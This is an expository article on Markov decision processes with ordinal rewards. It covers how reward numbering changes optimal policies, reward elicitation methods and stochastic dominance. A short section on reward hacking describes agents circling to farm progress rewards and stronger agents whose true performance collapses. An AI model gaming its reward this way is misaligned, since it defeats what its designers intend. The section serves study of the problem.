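# Ordinal rewards and reference points in Markov decision processes

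## Rewards in Markov decision processes and what their numbers mean

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. An agent starts in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state that depends partly on chance. Then it chooses again. The model came from operations research in the 1950s, and ecologists, economists and engineers have since adopted it. It is also the usual formal setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error.

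In a standard Markov decision process (MDP), every reward is a number, and the agent tries to maximize the total. When the reward is money or travel time, the numbers come with the problem. When it is a level of danger, the designer has to choose them, and may know that one outcome is worse than another but not by how much. *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) proposes a variant for such cases, in which the designer only ranks the possible rewards and names a reference point for the agent to beat. The variant's usefulness depends on how much the numbers matter in an ordinary MDP, where some of their features are pure convention and others affect what the agent does.

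### States, actions, policies and values

An MDP has finite sets of states and actions. A transition function P(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A reward function R(s, a) gives the reward for taking action a in state s. Current definitions still make that reward a single number. For example, the reward function in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns "a scalar value" for each transition.

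A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. A stationary policy uses the same rule at every step, and a deterministic policy never chooses at random. A history is the sequence of states and actions that the agent passes through. The policy, the starting state and the transition probabilities together determine how likely each possible history is.

To compare histories, the standard model adds up their rewards and gives later ones less weight. A discount factor β, at least 0 and below 1, sets the rate:

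value of a history = first reward + β × second reward + β² × third reward + …

With β = 0.5, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. In general the sum is 1/(1 − β). Designers sometimes use the plain total or the average reward per step instead. The plain total can grow without limit when the process never ends, so Weng uses the discounted sum.

The value of a policy in a state, written v(s), is the average of this discounted sum over all the histories that could follow. Nobody needs to list the histories to compute it, because values in different states hang together. If the policy prescribes action a in state s, then

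v(s) = R(s, a) + β × [the average of v(s′) over the next states s′, weighted by P(s, a, s′)].

The function v is the policy's value function. One policy is at least as good as another if its value is at least as high in every state, and a policy is optimal if it is at least as good as all the others. It is not obvious that such a policy exists, since one policy might do better from one state and a second policy from another. Under the discounted criterion there always is one, and it can be stationary and deterministic. Its values satisfy the Bellman equation, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives in the form

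V\*(s) = the maximum over actions a of { r(s, a) + β × E[V\*(s′)] },

where E stands for the average over next states. In each state, then, an optimal policy prescribes the action with the best sum of immediate reward and discounted future value.

### Two numberings, two optimal policies

Weng uses a two-state example to show how much the numbers assigned to rewards can matter. In state 1, the agent can choose between two actions. The first gives a "small" reward and leaves the agent in state 1. The second gives a "big" reward, and the agent then stays in state 1 or moves to state 2 with equal probability. State 2 has one action, which gives the reward "none" and returns the agent to state 1. The discount factor is 0.5. The designer knows only that "big" is better than "small" and "small" is better than "none".

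There are two deterministic stationary policies. Policy A always takes the first action in state 1 and so yields "small" forever. Policy B always takes the second action, which yields "big" each time the agent is in state 1 but also regularly sends it through state 2.

Suppose the designer writes 0 for "none", 1 for "small" and 2 for "big". From state 1, policy A is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. For policy B the recursion gives two equations:

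v(1) = 2 + 0.5 × [0.5 × v(1) + 0.5 × v(2)]

v(2) = 0 + 0.5 × v(1)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives v(1) = 2 + 0.375 × v(1), so v(1) = 2/0.625 = 3.2. Policy B therefore has the higher value, 3.2 compared with 2.

Now suppose the designer writes 0, 9 and 10 instead. Policy A is worth 18 and policy B is worth 10/0.625 = 16, so policy A has the higher value. Both sets of numbers match the ranking, and a designer who knew only the ranking could have chosen either.

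It helps to describe what a policy does separately from what its rewards are worth. To do this, Weng replaces each numeric reward with a list that has one entry per reward level, with a 1 for the level received and 0 for the others, and runs the same recursion on each entry separately. This gives the expected discounted number of times the policy yields each level.

For policy A from state 1 the counts are 2 "small" and nothing else. For policy B, let x be the count of "big" from state 1. The agent receives one "big" at once. After that it is either back in state 1, with x still to come, or in state 2, from which it returns to state 1 one step later:

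x = 1 + 0.5 × [0.5 × x + 0.5 × (0.5 × x)] = 1 + 0.375x, so x = 1.6.

Let y be the count of "none" from state 1. The agent receives none of it at first, and one in state 2 if it lands there:

y = 0 + 0.5 × [0.5 × y + 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 × y)] = 0.25 + 0.375y, so y = 0.4.

A policy's value is its counts multiplied by the reward numbers and added up, which reproduces the totals above.

| From state 1 | "none" | "small" | "big" | Value at 0, 1, 2 | Value at 0, 9, 10 |
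|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| Policy B | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 16 |

Given these counts and "none" at 0, the policies tie when 1.6 times "big" equals 2 times "small", so the threshold is where "big" is worth 1.25 times "small". The first numbering makes "big" worth twice as much as "small", well above the threshold, while the second makes it worth about 1.11 times as much, which is below. The threshold is the same when starting in state 2, because both policies then yield one "none" and continue from state 1 with all later rewards halved.

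The ratio at which the two policies tie depends on the discount factor. Solving the same equations for a general β gives a tie when "big" is worth 1 + β/2 times "small", which is 1.25 times at β = 0.5 and 1.45 times at β = 0.9. The ratio rises with β because detours reduce the total value more when future rewards count for more. A designer who thinks "big" is worth 1.3 times "small" should therefore choose policy B at β = 0.5 and policy A at β = 0.9.

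### Ordinal and interval scales

The two numberings have the same order but differ in the relative distances between their numbers. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, S. S. Stevens (1946) classified scales by which changes to their numbers preserve the information they record. On an ordinal scale, such as his example of mineral hardness, only the order carries information, so any change that preserves the order is permissible. On an interval scale, the distances between numbers carry information too, so the only permissible changes have the form x′ = ax + b, with a positive. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way. The steps from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius and from 20 to 30 are equal on both scales, but 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as warm" as 10, since the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit.

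The rewards of a standard MDP that never ends behave like temperatures. In 2012 Weng, in *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes*, proved that multiplying every reward by a positive number λ and adding any constant c leaves all preferences between policies as they were. The expected counts make the reason plain. Every step yields exactly one reward, so the counts of any policy add up to 1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1 − β), which is 2 in the example for policy A and policy B alike. The change therefore turns a value v into

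λv + c/(1 − β),

and the second term is the same for every policy. If the designer multiplies the numbers 0, 1, 2 by five and adds three, the levels become 3, 8 and 13. Policy A is then worth 16 and policy B 22, and B is still ahead. The proof works equally well for a process that stops after a fixed number of steps, with a different constant.

No such change turns 0, 1, 2 into 0, 9, 10, because rescaling preserves the ratio between steps. The step from "none" to "small" is as large as the step from "small" to "big" in the first numbering and nine times as large in the second. The tipping point can be stated in terms of this ratio, without mentioning zero. Policy B is better exactly when the step from "small" to "big" is more than a quarter of the step from "none" to "small".

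Stevens warned that a mean computed on ordinal data is wrong to the extent that the steps between ranks are unequal. Any change that preserves order keeps the same item at the median, but only linear changes keep the same item at the mean. Up to the factor 1/(1 − β), the value of a policy is such a mean, the average of the reward numbers weighted by each level's share of the counts. A designer who numbers three levels 0, 1, 2 for lack of a better choice is therefore averaging ranks. Stevens thought that this practice often led to fruitful results among psychologists and that outlawing it would probably serve no good purpose. In the two-state example, it does no harm if the true ratio of steps is above a quarter, but leads to the wrong policy if the ratio is below that.

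### How many numbers are left to choose

Since λ and c are free, the designer can use them to fix the numbers at the two ends of the ranking. Suppose the levels run from r1 (worst) to rn (best). Subtracting r1's number from every level's number, then dividing by the difference between the original numbers for rn and r1, sets the worst level to 0 and the best to 1 without changing any preference between policies. The designer then has only n − 2 numbers left to choose, one for each level in between.

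With two levels, fixing the lower at 0 and the higher at 1 leaves no number to choose. Weng proved a version of this in 2011 for tasks where every reward is either 0 or one other number, as when an agent has to reach a single kind of goal and all other states are equivalent. The size of the other number makes no difference as long as its sign stays the same. With three levels, the position of "small" between 0 and 1 still has to be chosen. The numbering 0, 1, 2 puts it at 0.5 and the numbering 0, 9, 10 puts it at 0.9, on opposite sides of the tipping point at 0.8. Weng writes in 2012 that the values need care once a problem has "more than three different rewards", but his own earlier example shows that they can need care with only three.

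All of this assumes that the histories being compared are equally long. In many tasks they aren't, because a game can end or a robot can leave the maze. Weng notes that his result fails when the process can reach a state in which the agent takes no further action. Without discounting, a route that ends after one step with a reward of 5 is better than a route that takes three steps with a reward of 1 each, which totals 3. If 2 is added to every reward, the long route becomes better, with a total of 9 against 7, because it receives the extra 2 three times. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) explain in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* that if a large enough constant is subtracted from every reward, the best policy is to finish as fast as possible, while adding a large enough constant encourages the agent to delay the end.

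In tasks of this kind, multiplying all rewards by a positive number is still safe, but adding a constant to them is not. Narens (1981) defines a ratio scale by this restriction: the proper assignments of numbers are the positive multiples of any one of them, as with length and weight. Zero now has a meaning, since it is what the agent receives for every step that stopping prevents, and the designer must decide how each reward level compares with stopping. With n levels, the designer must choose n − 1 numbers instead of n − 2.

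A designer can also change rewards differently in different states without changing the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions give the same ranking of all policies of an MDP if and only if some combination of three operations turns one into the other. The first multiplies every reward by a positive constant. The second shifts reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's average reward fixed. The third, potential shaping, assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds β × Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole history, these additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can influence. Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case in which Φ equals −c/(1 − β) everywhere.

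De Asis and colleagues use potential shaping to correct the constant shift in tasks that end. They treat the end as a state that loops on itself forever and gives zero reward, and they assign it a potential of zero. Subtracting b from each ordinary reward then requires subtracting b/(1 − β) from the last one, as if the shift had continued through all the steps the agent never took. Every episode loses the same discounted total, however long it lasts, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

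In some MDPs, the optimal policy stays the same across a range of values for the remaining rewards. In the two-state example, policy B is optimal for any value of "small" from 0 up to 0.8, so a designer who guessed 0.5 when the right figure was 0.7 would still get the optimal policy. But the width of that range depends on the transition probabilities and the discount factor, so it cannot be determined from the ranking alone.

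## Why reward values are hard to specify

The designer of an MDP can usually estimate its transition probabilities by running experiments or observing the system. There is no such procedure for rewards, and Weng asks what would justify choosing one reward value over another. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, give three reasons for the difficulty. People find it extremely hard to express the strength of their preferences in precise numbers. They have to do so for every state-action pair, and a problem with 90 states and 10 actions has 900 of them. They also tend to confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-term value, because a state can seem good merely for the states it leads to.

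A designer can leave something important out of the reward function, rank outcomes in the wrong order, or rank them correctly but choose numbers with the wrong distances between them. Ordinal rewards can help only with wrong distances, because the designer still has to decide what the reward levels describe and how to rank them.

### Missing criteria, wrong rankings and wrong magnitudes

Published reward functions for self-driving cars contain all of these mistakes. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 19 publications on driving agents trained by reinforcement learning and examined 10 in detail, writing to their authors where the papers left out information.

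"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" lists things that matter in driving, including progress, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. All 10 reward functions it reviews were judged to omit at least one item, though the paper describes this judgement as highly subjective. If a reward function counts progress and ignores passengers, for example, the agent may accelerate and brake violently. A ranking would have the same gap if its levels described only progress and collisions. A smooth kilometre and a jerky one would belong to the same level, so the agent would have no reason to favour the smooth one.

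For nine of the ten reward functions, the reviewers could also estimate the total reward for a car that stays parked and for one that drives without trouble until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine functions gave the higher total to the car that crashed.

A designer can rank single steps correctly and still choose reward values that rank whole drives wrongly. Suppose a car receives 1 point per kilometre, 0 for standing still and −10 for a crash. If it crashes halfway through a 40-kilometre trip, it ends with 20 − 10 = 10 points, more than the 0 points for staying parked. The fault here is the size of the penalty, so ordinal rewards could in principle address it.

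Other reward functions in the review rank single steps wrongly. In at least 13 of the 19 publications, they reward habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A car that changes lanes to avoid an unpredictable pedestrian then receives less reward than one that stays in its lane. According to its designers, one racing agent always tried to stay in the centre of the track, which was part of the reason it missed the best trajectories. An agent with ordinal rewards would do the same if its designer ranked the centre of the track highest.

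Two of the nine reward functions passed the crash test: they put a crash below staying parked. To check their magnitudes, Knox and colleagues added a third drive, in which the car reaches its destination, and computed the share p of successful trips at which driving is exactly as good as not driving:

value of staying parked = p × value of a successful trip + (1 − p) × value of a trip with a crash.

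If staying parked is worth 0, a successful trip 10 and a trip with a crash −90, then driving and staying parked have equal expected reward when the probability of success, p, is 0.9. Nine successes make up for one crash. If trips are 10 kilometres long and crashes happen at the halfway point, this reward function gives driving a higher expected reward than staying parked for any car that averages more than 95 kilometres per crash. Even the strictest of the nine published functions would favour driving for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the reviewers' estimate for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply. The two functions that passed the crash test ranked the outcomes correctly, but their magnitudes were still badly wrong.

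Small crash penalties have a practical purpose. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a penalty chosen for this purpose would have to grow as the agent improves, while the true reward is part of the task and should stay the same. They suggest fixing the true penalty first and then gradually raising the training penalty towards it.

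### How designers choose the numbers

All eight research teams that described their design process to the reviewers worked by trial and error. They wrote a reward function, trained an agent, looked at its behaviour and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function this way.

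The same researchers then watched 30 people design rewards for an agent. Most were doctoral students, and all had done research with reinforcement learning or passed an in-depth course on it. Each had an hour to train the agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its performance is the number of steps, out of 200, at which it is not hungry. The participants had to choose one reward for each combination of hunger and thirst, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

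To check a reward function, the researchers computed its optimal policy and compared the result with that of an agent rewarded only for not being hungry. In the easier layouts, with food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the participants' reward functions passed. Only 47% also passed when food and water were in opposite corners. The other 53% had described a different task from the one they were trying to describe, although the problem had just four reward values. Two of their reward functions show what went wrong:

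| State of the agent | Task measure | Participant 25 | Participant 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Participant 25 reasoned that not being thirsty is better than not being hungry. But in this task, quenching thirst is useful only because it allows the agent to eat. Under this participant's rewards, the optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at nearly every step. Participant 23 had remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would accumulate it at the water instead of looking for food, but still submitted a function that gave 0.5 for that state. This function works when the food is near, but when the food is far away, the agent again stays at the water.

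Most participants (83%) said at some point that they were choosing numbers according to how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Regan and Boutilier had described this confusion of immediate reward with long-term value in 2009. It can also be a problem for ordinal rewards. People evidently rank states from best to worst unprompted, so a model that needs only a ranking would suit them, but participant 25's ranking was wrong for the task, and a model with ordinal rewards would have used it without correction.

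Trial and error also tends to produce numbers that suit one learning algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and ended with one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier abandoned a function that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them replaced the values −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1 with −5, 15, 5 and 100. With a common deep-learning algorithm, agents trained on the abandoned values spent an average of 138,092 steps not hungry over 5,000 episodes, compared with 1,031 for agents trained on the final values. Much of the difference between the two sets is a scale factor of about 100. Multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it can affect how well an algorithm with fixed settings learns.

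In a separate computer experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different reward functions for the same task. They ranked the functions by the agents' performance, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1). A designer who finds reward values that work has therefore learned little about whether they will work under other settings. The experiments cover only one toy task, though, and they had a true measure of success from the start, which designers of driving agents lack.

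### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an agent collects high rewards through behaviour its designer did not want. In a common example, an agent rewarded for progress moves in circles, collecting the reward on every lap without ever reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues object that using this term unfairly blames the agent, which has correctly optimized a flawed reward function. They propose comparing the total reward for the unwanted behaviour with the total for the same behaviour changed as little as possible to remove the unwanted part. If the unwanted behaviour has the higher total, the reward function probably has a loophole.

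Training a more capable agent can make such loopholes worse. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports capability thresholds at which an agent's behaviour changes qualitatively and its true reward, as opposed to the reward it was trained on, drops sharply. A designer who tests a reward function by trial and error on a weak agent may therefore see no problem until they train a stronger agent on the same reward values. The paper treats this as a monitoring problem and proposes detectors for abnormal policies.

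Ordinal rewards don't prevent an agent from exploiting a reward for progress by going in circles. If "progress" is the highest reward level, a circling agent receives that level repeatedly, whatever number is assigned to it. The designer has to redefine progress, for instance by counting only ground that the agent has not covered before.

### Bounds instead of values

If the ranking is right and only the magnitudes are in doubt, a designer can keep numeric rewards and try to get by with less precision. Regan and Boutilier ask only for a lower and an upper bound on each reward and then choose a policy by minimax regret. The regret of a policy, for one particular set of reward values, is the amount by which its value falls short of the best policy for those values. Its maximum regret is the largest such shortfall for any values within the bounds. The method looks for the policy with the smallest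 maximum regret:

minimax regret = min over policies f of { max over rewards r within the bounds of [ value of the best policy under r − value of f under r ] }.

In the two-state example of the previous section, let "none" be 0 and "big" be 1, and suppose that the designer can only place "small" between 0.7 and 1. Policy A, which yields only "small", is then worth between 1.4 and 2, while policy B is worth 1.6 regardless. The regret of A is at most 0.2, when "small" is 0.7, and the regret of B is at most 0.4, when "small" is 1. An agent that follows A with probability 2/3 and B otherwise does better than either policy alone, with an expected regret of at most about 0.13.

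Most earlier work on uncertain MDPs used the maximin criterion, which selects the policy with the best worst-case value. In this example it selects B, whose worst-case value is 1.6 compared with 1.4 for A, even though B can fall short by twice as much. Regan and Boutilier consider maximin too conservative for this reason.

The drawback of minimax regret is that it is hard to compute. To find the worst case for a policy, the algorithm has to search over reward values and rival policies together, and the exact method needs a binary variable for every state-action pair. Regan and Boutilier found the exact method feasible only for small MDPs. Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues (2015) point out in *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. In Regan and Boutilier's tests, an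 approximation that lets the binary variables take fractional values was much faster, with an average error well under 10%.

If the remaining regret is too large, the designer answers a question of the form "Is this reward at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the reward's current interval, so either answer halves the interval. The most successful rule for choosing which reward to ask about multiplies the width of each reward's interval by how often the current policy, or the strongest competing policy, visits that state and action, then picks the reward with the largest product. Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each. On average, it took fewer than 50 questions to find a nearly optimal policy and fewer than 100 to reduce the maximum regret to zero.

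By the end of the questioning, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length, so most of the precision needed for a full specification would have made no difference to the policy. In a larger test of allocating computing resources to servers, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. On average, these questions covered only about 107 of the 900 rewards.

Answering a question about a bound on a reward still requires the designer to judge a number. Regan and Boutilier note that the designer can do this by comparing a sure outcome with a gamble between two others, but Gilbert and colleagues think such questions can still be difficult. Regan and Boutilier later reduced the burden, in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, for rewards that are sums of separate parts, such as a server's usefulness and a penalty for moving resources.

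### Comparisons instead of bounds

Weng and Zanuttini (2013), in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, start from the ranking of the rewards and require no bounds on them. Their algorithm builds on value iteration, a standard way of solving MDPs that sets the value of every state to zero and then applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. The interactive version replaces the values with counts of reward levels, and in each state it chooses the action with the better list of counts. When the ranking and earlier answers don't determine which list is better, a person, called the tutor, compares them.

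On the two-state example, the first question comes in the second round. At the outset the algorithm has "none" at 0, "big" at 1 and "small" at an unknown value u in between. In the first round only immediate rewards count, and the second action wins in state 1 because "big" is better than "small". The second round adds what follows, discounted by half:

first action: 1 "small" + 0.5 "big", worth u + 0.5

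second action: 1.25 "big" + 0.25 "none", worth 1.25

The first action is better if u is above 0.75 and worse if u is below it. To check whether the better action is already determined, the algorithm computes the smallest and largest possible difference in value between the two bundles, given what is known about u. Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, the difference can have either sign, and the algorithm has to query the person. After both bundles are multiplied by four and the two "big" they share are removed, the question is whether the person would rather have four "small", or three "big" and one "none".

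Suppose the person chooses the three "big" and one "none". The algorithm records that u is at most 0.75. The two actions would tie at u = 0.8125 in the third round, at about 0.797 in the fourth, and then ever closer to 0.8. These values are all above 0.75, so no further question arises and the algorithm settles on policy B. If the person chooses the four "small" instead, there is one more question, which sets five "small" against four "big" and one "none". This is the exact tipping point between policies A and B, so the answer determines which policy the algorithm selects.

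The person never has to state a value for "small", but each answer still places its value u on one side of a threshold. Someone who has no opinion about how many "small" rewards make up for a "none" cannot answer. The example also makes the method look easier than it usually is, because most problems have more reward levels, and the bundles then contain fractional, discounted amounts of many of them.

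Weng and Zanuttini proved that the number of questions grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. In practice it can still be well over a hundred, and Gilbert and colleagues found three ways to reduce it. The first is to compute the bundles for all actions before asking anything, because a third action may be better than both of the two being compared. The second is to start with the question that divides the remaining possible reward values most evenly. The third is to tolerate small errors in the early rounds, when the counts are still provisional. They tested these changes on the task of allocating resources to servers and on a simulated assistant that prompts a person with dementia through an activity such as washing hands. The table gives the average number of questions over 20 runs as they added the changes one at a time.

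| Version of the algorithm | Server resources | Dementia assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 188.65 | 169.85 |
| Delayed questions | 108.9 | 114.7 |
| Delayed, most informative first | 86.9 | 77.85 |
| Delayed, most informative first, early errors tolerated | 66.3 | 71.2 |

On random MDPs, the number of questions the algorithm needed depended much more on the number of reward levels than on the number of states, which is encouraging for problems with many states but few reward levels. But these counts exclude the work of ranking the rewards, because the algorithm takes the ranking as given. The answers also came from randomly generated reward values, so the tests don't measure how well people can answer the questions.

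Waiting even longer before asking questions further reduces the number needed. When Gilbert and colleagues postponed questions for three rounds, about 25 were enough for random MDPs with 50 states and 10 reward levels. However, the algorithm has to keep many candidate bundles for each state, and their number can become very large. Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy separate the two stages completely. Their method first computes, without any questions, an approximate set of policies that could be optimal for some reward values, and then elicits the user's preferences.

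Even ranking rewards can be hard. In a navigation problem, a designer may not know how to rank single moves but may find it easy to say which of two routes is better. Weng (2017) shows in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* that a ranking of whole histories can replace the ranking of rewards in such cases. The designer needs to rank as many histories as there are reward levels, and no history's counts of those levels may be a weighted sum of the other histories' counts. The designer can then use linear algebra to express every reward level in terms of the ranked histories.

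### Wrong answers

Interactive value iteration treats every answer as true. If "small" is really worth 0.9 and the person mistakenly chooses the three "big" and one "none", the algorithm rules out every value above 0.75, including the correct one. It then asks no more questions and returns policy B, which is worth 1.6, although policy A is worth 1.8. Weng, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier warn in *Interactive Q-Learning with Ordinal Rewards and Unreliable Tutor* that the set of possible reward values may easily collapse when answers are wrong.

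Their alternative is to treat answers as evidence. They assume that the person chooses the first of two bundles with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−c × [value of the first bundle − value of the second])),

where c measures the person's reliability. At c = 0 the answers are random, and as c grows they approach certainty. Mistakes are thus most likely when the bundles are close in value, which is also when they cost least. The algorithm looks for the reward values that make the answers so far most probable, and it repeats the estimate on random resamples of those answers to see how much it varies. If the model is confident about a new comparison, the algorithm uses the model's prediction. Otherwise it asks.

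Weng and colleagues combined this with Q-learning, a method that learns the values of actions from experience and doesn't need the transition probabilities. In random MDPs, the algorithm asked the tutor to make between about 8% and 20% of its comparisons, and the share rose with the number of reward levels. Using the model for the rest led to an average loss below 1%. The researchers measured this loss against an agent that always consults the tutor, which they equate with learning from the true rewards. The result therefore shows how much is lost by replacing the tutor with a model, but not how much would be lost if the tutor answered wrongly. The number of questions is a more serious obstacle. Each run had 100,000 steps with at least one comparison per step, so even a tenth of the comparisons would be at least 10,000 questions, far more than a person could be expected to answer.

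## What a ranking of rewards settles on its own

All the methods above use questions to recover missing numerical rewards. Weng's ordinal model only ranks the rewards, so it is unclear how many decisions the ranking alone can determine.

### Counting rewards instead of adding them

An MDP with ordinal rewards has the same states, actions and transition probabilities as a standard one, but R(s, a) is a level on a scale r1 < r2 < … < rn instead of a number. The designer must be able to rank any two levels. In one of Weng's examples, a robot crosses hostile terrain, and each step is "very dangerous", "dangerous", "mildly dangerous" or "safe". Weng calls the model "semi-qualitative" because the transition probabilities are still numbers.

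The agent cannot add up such rewards, because "dangerous" plus "safe" is not a level on the scale. Numbering the levels to get a sum brings back the arbitrary numbers. Comparing whole sequences of levels is also impractical when histories are long or infinite. Weng therefore counts how often each level occurs. A history becomes a vector N = (N1, …, Nn), where Nk is the number of times the agent receives rk. If the robot takes one dangerous step and six safe ones, the vector is (0, 1, 0, 6). With a discount factor β, a reward that arrives t steps after the first adds β^t to its count instead of 1. The average of these vectors over all the histories a policy can produce is the list of expected counts from the two-state example.

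Using counts this way assumes that two histories with the same counts are equally good. Weng considers this natural and points out that standard MDPs assume it too, since their values depend only on the counts. But the counts leave out the order in which the rewards arrive. Without discounting, three dangerous steps in a row have the same vector as three spread over a day, even if the robot's motors can only cope with them when they are spread out.

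With discounting, the timing of a reward affects its weight, but very different histories can still have the same vector. For example, when β = 0.5, "big" once followed by "small" forever has the same vector as "small" once followed by "big" forever. The first reward has weight 1, and all the later ones together have weight 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1, so both histories count as one "big" and one "small". A designer who much prefers the second history cannot express that preference at this discount factor, whether or not the rewards are given numbers.

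Averaging over histories loses information as well. Suppose one policy tosses a coin at the start and is then either safe forever or very dangerous forever, while another tosses a new coin at every step. Both policies have the same expected counts, but under the first, half the robots stay in danger forever.

A designer can restore some of what is missing by adding states and levels. If a second dangerous step in a row is worse than the first, the state can record the previous step and the scale can have a separate level for the repetition. Other preferences still don't fit, even though the past doesn't affect which continuation is better. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) describes a more general model in which each step contributes its own reward and multiplies all future rewards by some factor. A step that damages the robot might halve the importance of everything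 after it, which counts with one fixed discount factor cannot represent.

### Stochastic dominance

All policies have the same total count, so dividing by it turns the counts into shares without affecting any comparison. In the two-state example, the discounted shares are 100% "small" for policy A, and 80% "big" and 20% "none" for policy B. Comparing these shares level by level would be useless because they add up to 1, so no policy can have a larger share at every level.

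It makes more sense to compare policies by G_i, the share of a policy's rewards at level r_i or better. One policy stochastically dominates another if its G_i is at least as large for every i.

| From state 1 | "none" or better | "small" or better | "big" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Policy A has the larger share at "small" or better and policy B has the larger share of "big", so neither dominates the other.

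Dominance has an exact interpretation in terms of the missing numbers. Let u(r_i) be any numeric value for level r_i that respects the ranking. The average reward of a policy is then

u(r1) + G_2 × [u(r2) − u(r1)] + G_3 × [u(r3) − u(r2)] + … + G_n × [u(rn) − u(rn−1)].

Every reward is worth at least u(r1), a share G_2 of them is worth at least one step more, a share G_3 at least another step, and so on. With the numbering 0, 1, 2, each step is 1, so policy B averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. Multiplying by the total count of 2 gives the familiar value of 3.2.

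All the steps in brackets are positive. If one policy's G_i is at least as large as the other's at every level, no numbering can give it the lower value. If its G_i is smaller at any level, the designer can give it the lower value by making the step up to that level large enough to outweigh the others. One policy therefore dominates another exactly when every numbering that respects the ranking gives it at least as high a value. The numberings 0, 1, 2 and 0, 9, 10 put policies A and B in opposite orders, so neither dominates. Given the counts, a ranking settles the comparisons in which one policy dominates, and no others.

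With two reward levels, the ranking settles every comparison between policies, because only G_2 can differ and the policy with the larger G_2 dominates. This agrees with the earlier finding that two levels leave no number to choose. With three or more levels, one policy can have the larger G_2 and another the larger G_3, in which case neither dominates.

In the two-state example, dominance eliminates no stationary policy, including the infinitely many random ones. An agent in state 1 can choose at random, taking the second action with some probability q. Whatever q is, the agent receives one "none" for every four "big", in discounted terms. A higher q means more of both, so no value of q gives a policy that dominates another.

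A ranking alone is more useful for choosing between variants of the same plan. If the second action led to state 2 only a quarter of the time instead of half, policy B would yield about 89% "big" and 11% "none". This version dominates the original policy B, and the designer can see that without knowing what "big" is worth. But it still doesn't dominate policy A, because no policy with any chance of "none" can, even if that chance is one in a million and every other reward is "big".

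Weng treats dominance as a minimum requirement for any reasonable rule and looks for rules that also settle the remaining cases. Some obvious rules fail this requirement, such as choosing the policy whose most frequent reward is best. If one policy has shares of 0.4, 0.6 and 0 for r1, r2 and r3, and another has shares of 0.39, 0.3 and 0.31, their most frequent rewards are r2 and r1 respectively. Under this rule, the first policy wins. But the second dominates it, because its share of rewards at r2 or better is 0.61 against 0.6, and its share of r3 is 0.31 against 0.

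Dominance can also be used to constrain policies rather than to choose the best one. *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (Haskell and Jain, 2012) places such constraints on the distribution of a policy's rewards to limit risk. The constraints are linear in how often the policy uses each state-action pair, so linear programming can efficiently find the best policy that satisfies them. However, the designer still needs the model's numeric rewards to choose among the policies that satisfy the constraints.

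### Lexicographic rules

The simplest way to complete the order without numbers is to compare policies the way a dictionary orders words. The designer first compares their shares of the best level, rn, and prefers the policy with the larger share. If those shares are equal, the designer compares the shares of the next level, rn−1, and so on down the scale. This lexicographic rule agrees with dominance wherever dominance applies, and it ranks any two policies whose shares differ. In the two-state example it selects policy B, because 0.8 is more than 0.

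Weng rejects the rule because it allows no compensation between levels, so a single best reward beats a hundred second-best ones. The consequence is harsher in an MDP, where histories of equal length contain equally many rewards. The history with the single best reward also contains 99 others, and the rule ranks it higher even if all of those are the worst level on the scale. The lexicographic rule would still select policy B over a steady supply of "small" if state 2 held the agent for a thousand steps of "none" after each visit.

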